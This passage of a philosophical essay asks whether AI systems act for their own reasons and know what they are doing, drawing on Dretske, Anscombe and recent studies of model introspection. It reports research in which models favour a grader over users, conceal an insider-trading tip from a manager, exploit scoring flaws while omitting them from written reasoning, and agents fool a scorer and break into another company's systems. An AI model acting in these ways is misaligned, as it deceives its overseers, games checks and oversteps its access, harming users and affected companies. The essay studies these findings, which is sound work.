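In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa allows that AI systems can be agents of a minimal kind. A minimal agent is distinct from its surroundings and acts in them by itself, according to a goal or norm. In an AI system, she argues, people set that goal, so nobody can properly analyse the system's agency without mentioning them. She imagines an app that monitors its users' mental health and, when the signs are unclear, overestimates the risk of self-harm. This makes sense because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, which we can't see by studying only the software. Any goals such a system sets for itself are sub-goals that serve the designers' goal.

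Popa extends this to artificial life. If scientists created organisms that could reproduce, she says, we would explain even their offspring by the aims of the research, perhaps because breeding was cheaper than making each generation from scratch. This seems right for the first few generations. But if the organisms escaped and bred for a thousand more, the scientists' reasons for letting them breed would explain very little about why one of them was hiding from another.

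Her main concern is responsibility, and she is persuasive about it. When the app fails, we can't decide who is to blame without knowing what its designers were trying to do. But when an employee causes harm, we also ask about the employer's aims, and we don't conclude that the employee had no intentions.

### How learning could give a system its own reasons

The American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a different source of ownership. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he asked how the *meaning* of a state could make any difference to what the state causes. When a soprano's singing shatters a glass, her words mean something, but the glass would have shattered whatever they meant. Davidson's theory similarly has trouble explaining how the event in Ruth's brain could make her hand rise because that event was a decision to vote.

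Dretske distinguished what sets off a movement from what made the system such that this state sets off that movement. A rat in a cage with a light and a bar can illustrate the idea:

1. A state in the rat's brain occurs whenever the light is on. At first, it has no effect on what the rat does with the bar.
2. The rat happens to press the bar from time to time, and gets food only if the light is on.
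3. The food strengthens the connection between the brain state and pressing.
4. From then on, the brain state makes the rat press the bar.

The state now sets off the movement through its electrical and chemical properties, but it came to do so because it indicated the light. If it had indicated passing lorries instead, the food would not have strengthened the connection. So the state's meaning helps explain why it sets off the movement.

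Dretske treated inherited reflexes differently. A moth that dodges when it hears a bat is wired that way because of what happened to its ancestors. What the moth's own internal state indicates played no part in forming the connection between that state and the dodge. On his view, an individual can gain reasons of its own through learning but not through evolution alone. This is a problem for the idea that evolution gives organisms an advantage over trained machines.

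Training a neural network resembles the rat's history, because the algorithm strengthens connections that make use of what the activations indicate. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2022 that machines therefore meet Dretske's condition quite easily, even a network that learns to label photographs. Butlin thinks an agent must also have learned to produce outputs for the sake of what they make possible later. A network's labels do not affect which photograph it receives next, but a system that learns chess by reinforcement may sacrifice a piece because this leads to a win twenty moves later. Language models first learn to predict text, which is more like labelling photographs, and then learn by reinforcement on tasks where early steps affect later ones.

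In 2023 Butlin argued that *model-based* reinforcement learning systems act for reasons, because they represent what each action would lead to and how valuable the result would be, and choose on that basis. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, quotes Butlin's conclusion that they act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals", and replies that this standard is too weak. The parts of a person's brain that control her reach for a cup may also calculate outcomes, but she can't reflect on those calculations, and they are not her reasons for reaching. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether a system could act for reasons without meeting all of these conditions. It probably could, if Anscombe was right that a cat can stalk a bird with an intention.

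Much in Dretske's theory also depends on the past. In an account of the debate, the philosopher Rosa Cao mentions the problem of Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that lightning creates by chance in a swamp. Swampman has learned nothing, so on Dretske's theory he would have no reason for anything he did on his first day, even if he walked to the person's house and cooked dinner.

### A profile of agency

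Dung thinks it is a mistake to look for a single property that agents have and other things lack. He proposes five dimensions, on which a system can score high or low independently. When he wrote, he rated plain language models as lacking even minimal efficacy, because they only produced text for people to act on. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have a different profile:

| Dimension | What raises it | The agents at Hugging Face |
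|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Aiming for a state in many situations, and weighing possible outcomes | Kept looking for ways to fool a scorer |
| Autonomy | Starting to act unprompted, and relying on learning | Needed a program to start them, but did things nobody had planned |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a person's help | Gained access to another company's systems |
| Planning | Choosing steps for their later usefulness, over long periods | Worked towards their aims for days |
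| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and reflecting on one's reasons | Wrote about whether to go on, though we don't know how far this guided them |

No row covers whether the agents' purposes were their own. The autonomy row comes closest, since Dung gives a system credit for developing goals that its designer did not deliberately give it. By that standard, the CoinRun agent's habit of running to the end of the level counts towards its autonomy. Shea would say that the habit is no more the agent's own than collecting coins would have been.

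### Why should evolution count and training not?

Kantians who deny that a machine can give itself laws face a version of this question. One possible answer is that training, unlike evolution, has a trainer. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* observes that users' demands are the selective pressure on AI systems, and concludes that the systems have "acquired preferences" and no "inherent values".

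Sheepdogs make this answer doubtful. Shepherds bred them for herding over many generations, and still train each dog with praise and food. The herding serves the farmer, but a sheepdog that tries to round up children in a park is surely doing what *it* wants. A defender can say that breeders only redirected wants that dogs already had as animals. That may be so, but her argument then depends on the dog being alive and no longer on the absence of a trainer.

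Evolution doesn't always favour what is good for the organism, so this is a doubtful way to distinguish it from training. A honeybee that stings a person usually dies, but selection favoured stinging because it protected the hive. People also form intentions that selection would be unlikely to favour, such as a couple's decision never to have children. Ruth Millikan, who explains purposes by evolutionary functions, saw no interesting line between biological purposes and the purposes of intentions. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* replies that the brain mechanisms behind an intention may have a biological function, but that this function need not be the only source of the intention's purpose. If so, the couple's decision doesn't get its purpose from evolutionary history alone, and a machine's lack of such a history does not show that it can't have intentions.

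Self-maintenance is a better criterion. A bird that stops finding food dies, so it has something at stake in what it does, while a model's weights stay on a disk whether or not the model ever completes a task. This difference may well matter to whether anything can be good or bad *for* an AI system, but it is less clear that intending depends on it. Suppose nurses and machines meet all of a patient's needs, and she spends the afternoon on a chess problem. Solving it will not help keep her alive, but she certainly intends to solve it. We could say that she can intend this only because her ancestors had to keep themselves alive, but then we are appealing to history again.

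Engineers might also try to build systems that choose their own goals. *Subjective functions* (2025) proposes objectives that depend on features of the agent rather than on an external task. One example uses how large the agent expects its prediction errors to be. Such an agent might look for situations it could not yet predict, and move on once it had learned them. People would still have chosen the rule it used to pick its goals, but the goals could be its own, just as a child's interest in beetles is the child's own even though evolution gave children their curiosity.

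### Whose side a trained model takes

Experiments can at least show whether a model's goals match those of the people it works for. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted.

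As training went on, the model became more likely to follow what it had learned about the grader, even when that conflicted with what it had learned about everyone else. This is a problem for anyone who says that an AI system simply acts on the goals of its users or makers, but not for Shea. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly, so we would expect it to strengthen a tendency to please the grader, and people chose the grader for their own purposes.

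### Testing where a deceptive objective comes from

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, asks whether an objective belongs to the model. He used two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and a simulated investment firm. A trading system called Alpha has traded on a secret tip about a merger, and its manager, Amy, asks about the tip. Shkolnikov compared the probabilities each model gave to the honest answer and the concealing one, before random sampling could choose between them.

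The models leaned more towards concealment when Amy did not already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. Concealment made no difference to the money, so the models were responding to what Amy knew. The effect depended heavily on wording. For Gemma, it was 59 points when Shkolnikov framed the question positively and 8 when he framed it negatively.

He then gave Alpha the objective of maximising quarterly returns. Concealing the tip protected the gains from the trade in some versions and forfeited them in others. A model following the objective should have become more honest when honesty paid. Instead, the instruction made both models somewhat more likely to conceal the tip in either case. This is only weak evidence, because the models did poorly on questions that checked whether they understood the payoffs.

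Another test compared giving a model only a motive with giving it both a motive and a plan. Some prompts told Alpha to preserve its gains and explained that honesty would forfeit them. Others also told it to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this tactic raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 48 points and Qwen's by 24. When Shkolnikov let the models reason first but cut off their reasoning before they committed to an answer, the increases were 36 and 29 points.

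Shkolnikov says that none of his tests shows that the deceptive objective is the model's own, because it could have come from the prompt or the training. He compares such a model to someone reading out a misleading script written by another person. He takes the same view of the Hugging Face agents, since their objective came from the task prompt and a program kept running them until they met a stopping condition. That explains why they kept working on ExploitGym, but the prompt contained no instruction to deceive a scorer.

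Shkolnikov argues more generally that a model's training and input determine its behaviour, apart from some randomness, so we never need an objective of the model's own to explain what it does. Like the argument from mechanism, this would prove too much if we applied it to people. Someone whose parents brought her up to be ambitious still has ambitions of her own. Training may likewise give a model an objective, and then we can explain its behaviour by both the training and the objective. Shkolnikov says that bacteria and Venus flytraps have biological objectives, even though evolution gave them those objectives.

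### What would show that an objective is the model's own?

The answer depends on what "own" means. It might mean that the model itself holds the objective, independently of any particular prompt or the program that runs the model. Researchers could test whether the tendency to please graders persists across unrelated tasks, different programs running the model, and prompts that mention no grader or give the model a character who does not care about grades. They would also have to examine the model's internal workings. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervening on systems to distinguish those that only appear to have goals from those that store and stabilise them.

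The evidence would be convincing if the model kept to one objective in all these settings, gave up other rewards for it, and fitted its remaining goals around it, as Shea's coherence requirement implies. Changing one internal state should then redirect the model in every setting at once. It would not be enough for the model to keep going after researchers removed the program around it, because, as Shkolnikov points out, a model with no objective would also keep producing text until it reached a stopping marker.

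Even this result would not show that the objective is the system's "own" in Shea's sense, because developers could have trained it into the model for their own purposes. Researchers would have to study the objective's origin and find that the system has it because pursuing it had kept the system, or earlier ones like it, running. The imagined agents that rent their own servers could meet this condition, but a model that stays in service because customers like its answers would not.

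## Does a machine know what it is doing?

An agent can pursue an objective without knowing that it does, wherever the objective comes from. A moth that dodges a bat presumably doesn't know that it is escaping. Anscombeans and Kantians expect an agent with intentions to know what it is doing. The man at the pump knows what he is doing without watching his arm, and Ruth knows that she is voting without needing to notice that her hand is in the air. Following Schwenkler, Zhang and Varshney add in *Conceptualizing Agency* that people can also explain *why* they are acting without observing themselves.

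A language model that has just booked a slow train can write, "I chose it because you wanted the cheapest fare." This is little evidence that the model knows what it is doing in the way a person does, because it can read its own transcript and may know what it did only by observation, as the detective knows what the shopper bought.

### Evidence that a report comes from within

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released by Anthropic in October 2025) sets out conditions for telling the two cases apart. The model's report has to be accurate. It has to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This dependence must run inside the network, not through anything the model has already written. A model that calls itself a transformer may be right, but it fails the second condition if it only learned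 the phrase in training. A model fails the third if it concludes that someone has tampered with it because it reread strange sentences it had written.

Lindsey's fourth condition requires the model to represent the state *as* a state of its own before putting it into words. An Anscombean has reason to resist this condition. While Vashti makes her soufflé, she is thinking about eggs, not about her intentions concerning eggs, and a thought about her own thoughts might only be inward observation. For practical knowledge, it matters more that the state underlying the report also directs the action.

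### A word in the model's mouth

In his most relevant experiment, Lindsey gives a model a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and asks it to name the word that comes to mind. He then writes the model's answer for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread", and asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically reply that it was an accident. They could reach this answer by rereading the text, since "bread" is an odd response to a sentence about a painting.

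So Lindsey recorded the pattern of activation that occurs when the model is about to talk about bread. Without changing the text, he added this pattern to the model's activations while it was reading the sentence, before the planted word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 was then less likely to call the word an accident, and in Lindsey's examples it made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind.

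He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The matching concept had more effect than an unrelated one. Adding the matching concept after the planted word, while the model was reading his question, did not have a similar effect. Of the nine Claude models he tested, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 changed their answers most, and many of the others changed theirs less.

The models' answers therefore depended on an earlier internal state that could not be inferred from the text. It is less clear that this state was an intention. The task was to name whatever word came to mind, so a state meaning "this sentence brings bread to mind" would explain the answers as well as one meaning "I am going to say bread". Lindsey himself suggests that the mechanism could be a fairly simple circuit that checks how likely the output was given the earlier activations.

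The study's headline success rate comes from a different test, in which Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, before the concept had appeared in its text. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one.

### Noticing that something is wrong

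Several groups repeated the injected-thought test in 2026 on models whose weights are public. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Qwen detected an injection in up to 54 per cent of its coherent responses, depending on where in the network the concept was injected, but named the right concept in at most 14 per cent. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". They conclude that the models can tell that something has happened to them but not what.

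Some of Qwen's detections look like a general readiness to agree. At one setting, an injection also led it to answer yes 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often to the real question, so readiness to agree does not explain the whole effect.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tried to push models towards a concept through the prompt alone, without directly changing their activations. Four open models still often reported that a concept had been injected into their activations, even after the researchers had explained the difference between prompting and injection. The models may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

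A model's denials are no more trustworthy than its claims. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found features in Gemma 3 27B that favour the answer "No" by default but can be suppressed by an injected concept. They suspected that later training also teaches models to deny having inner states. When they removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, the model's detection rate for injected concepts rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs of an injection inside models whose written answers denied it.

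An alarm of this kind falls far short of practical knowledge. A driver can feel that something is wrong with her car without knowing where she is driving. Lindsey's test with the planted word is better evidence, because the model's answer depended on *which* concept he had added.

### Comparing an answer with a plan

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) ran a related test on Llama-3.1-70B, using requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Across 50 attempts at each request, the model kept returning to the same few topics. The researchers take this as a sign that it settles on a topic before writing its first word. In some runs they started the model's answer with "Haggis is", and the model then had to judge whether someone else had written that opening.

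Replacing the activations stored from the user's request with those from a request about haggis could reverse this judgement, so that the model no longer identified the planted opening as someone else's. When the model had chosen the food itself, the same swap could make it report wrongly that someone had started the answer for it. Such swaps produced false reports in all eight subjects tested, and suppressed correct reports of a planted opening in all five subjects where the model had reliably made them.

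The swap worked even when made after the answer was complete, just before the verdict, so the model seems to use the stored topic only when it needs to make a judgement. If the opening departs from the planned topic, the model becomes less certain about each next word as it writes. But the internal surprise signal that contributes to this uncertainty played no part in the verdict. The verdict apparently doesn't draw on whatever registers the mismatch during writing, which makes it harder to call the verdict practical knowledge.

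Other models seem to judge whether they meant a response by reading what they supposedly wrote. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) put Lindsey's question to ten open models after forcing them to begin answering requests they would normally refuse. On average, the models claimed 25.3 per cent of these responses as intended. When they disowned a response, they mostly cited safety rules. Once the researchers suppressed the models' tendency to refuse, the difference in how they judged forced and natural answers almost vanished. This suggests that the models reasoned, "I wouldn't say that, so I can't have meant it", an inference anyone could make about a friend.

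The answers also depended on how the question was worded. When Nguyen and colleagues instead asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", three Qwen models answered no almost every time, whether or not anyone had.

Harmless preferences allow a fairer test. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found questions that a model answered consistently, such as whether it would choose indie games or blockbusters. They then inserted text favouring the other option as if the model had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on the kind, and never denied writing text that was its own. On longer programming tasks, however, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.5 sometimes judged authorship by hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left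 behind.

With two of the three kinds of insertion, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference in about a quarter of trials without identifying the inserted text as foreign. For Anscombe, correcting the performance, as when a shopper puts back the margarine and takes butter, is a mark of practical knowledge. Opus 4.5 made this kind of correction in those trials, but didn't report that anything had gone wrong.

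### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but these experiments are still needed because that reasoning often leaves out something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

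They also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent.

A model's written reasoning doesn't only report what it is doing, but also helps produce what it does next. A man can follow a shopping list that doesn't mention the advertisement that made him want butter. Similarly, a model that leaves a hint out of its reasoning has given a poor record of what influenced it, but it may still be acting on the plan it wrote. The exploited scoring flaw is more serious. A model that picks a wrong answer because the scoring favours it, and then defends the answer on its merits, has misdescribed what it is doing.

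### Stockings and photographs

People also misreport the causes of their behaviour. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. None of them mentioned its position when asked for their reasons, and almost all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour much as an observer would, using plausible theories about what would cause it.

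Those shoppers still knew that they were choosing stockings. Anscombe claimed that agents know what they are doing and for what reason, not that they know every influence on them. A model that fails to mention a professor's opinion is in a similar position, and the omission alone does not show that it has no idea what it is doing.

*Choice blindness* is a harder case. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they defended a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

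This is similar to Lindsey's experiment, in which Opus 4.1 explained why it had meant to say "bread", and even more similar to the test with games, in which Opus 4.5 caught between 9 and 35 per cent of the insertions. The tasks differ too much to compare how well people and the model did, but anyone who concludes from the model's misses that it lacks self-knowledge has to explain why people's misses with the photographs don't show the same about them.

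There is a better reason to treat the cases differently. People rarely make mistakes of this kind. Someone making an omelette, for example, hardly ever needs to be told that she is making one. Models also routinely give correct accounts of their work, but they could have taken almost all of these accounts from their own transcripts. Their everyday successes are therefore much weaker evidence than a person's that they know what they are doing.

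### Practical knowledge or self-observation?

Even if engineers made these reports perfectly reliable, so that a model always described the state that had produced its action, the model might still be only a very good observer of itself. A patient who learned of her own decision from a brain scan would know about it in the same way her doctor does. Having information about itself that outsiders lack would not be enough to make the model more than an observer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first. The first model had information that the second lacked, but it was still making predictions, and a student can predict that she will fail an exam without intending to.

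In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) gives a different reason for doubt. He accepts that models may report their internal states reliably, but he thinks this shows only a causal connection. He holds that to make a commitment, one must belong to a practice in which others can demand reasons, impose sanctions, and withdraw one's standing, and that no evidence about a system's behaviour could show that it meets this condition. Zhang and Varshney similarly hold that giving reasons requires another conscious being who can understand and challenge them, and that AI systems can only simulate giving reasons.

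This is more plausible as an account of accountability than of knowledge. A castaway building a raft knows that she is building a raft, though nobody is there to hold her accountable. Fenoglio could reply that she learned to give reasons in a community. But he leaves open whether future institutions might give machines the standing he describes. If they did, a machine could gain practical knowledge overnight without any change in how it worked. It would be strange for knowledge to change this way, though legal and social statuses often do.

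The comparison with the gauge is a stronger objection, but it also suggests an answer. We repair a gauge that disagrees with the tank, whereas the shopper changes what is in his basket when it disagrees with his list. A causal link between state and report could fit either case. The report may come from a second state that tracks whatever is directing the action, or from a single state that both directs the action and sets the standard for correcting it. If it comes from a single state, the report would *express* what the agent is set on doing, as Ruth's "I'm voting for the motion" does. Even an Anscombean needs some causal link here, since without one the agent would be like the talking leaves, whose thoughts made no difference to where they went.

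Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, offer some evidence that a model can move towards the second arrangement. They trained a Qwen model to make choices for fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy, according to hidden weights on attributes such as price and noise. They never trained it to describe those weights. Early in training, its choices fitted the hidden weights with a correlation of 0.82, but its descriptions of its preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After more training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

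They then compared 32 models that described their preferences accurately with 32 that did not. In the accurate models, the same layer mattered most for choosing and for reporting, whereas in the others the choice depended most on a later layer. On a scale where 1 would mean that the two tasks used the network in the same way, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08, so even the accurate models were far from using a single state for both tasks. The reports were also about a character's standing preferences, not something the model was doing at the time.

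The agent that books trains could provide a more direct test. Researchers would secretly replace its booking with one for the express and see whether it cancels the ticket. They would also ask it what it is doing, with the transcript hidden so that it could not read the answer there. Then they would alter the internal state that represents the goal of finding the lowest fare and repeat the test. If the agent's report changed but it still cancelled the express ticket, the report would be like a gauge, and a misleading one. If the agent now said it was getting the passenger there early and also kept the express ticket, it would be hard to say why its report should count as mere self-observation.

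Ruth can work out what she is going to do by considering whether the motion deserves her vote. A Kantian would therefore want to test the agent by giving it a reason to act differently, as well as by altering its activations. Someone could tell it that the slow train arrives after the wedding the passenger is travelling to attend. An agent that knew its own action in the Kantian way would rebook because the train arrives too late, and would change its account of what it was doing for the same reason.
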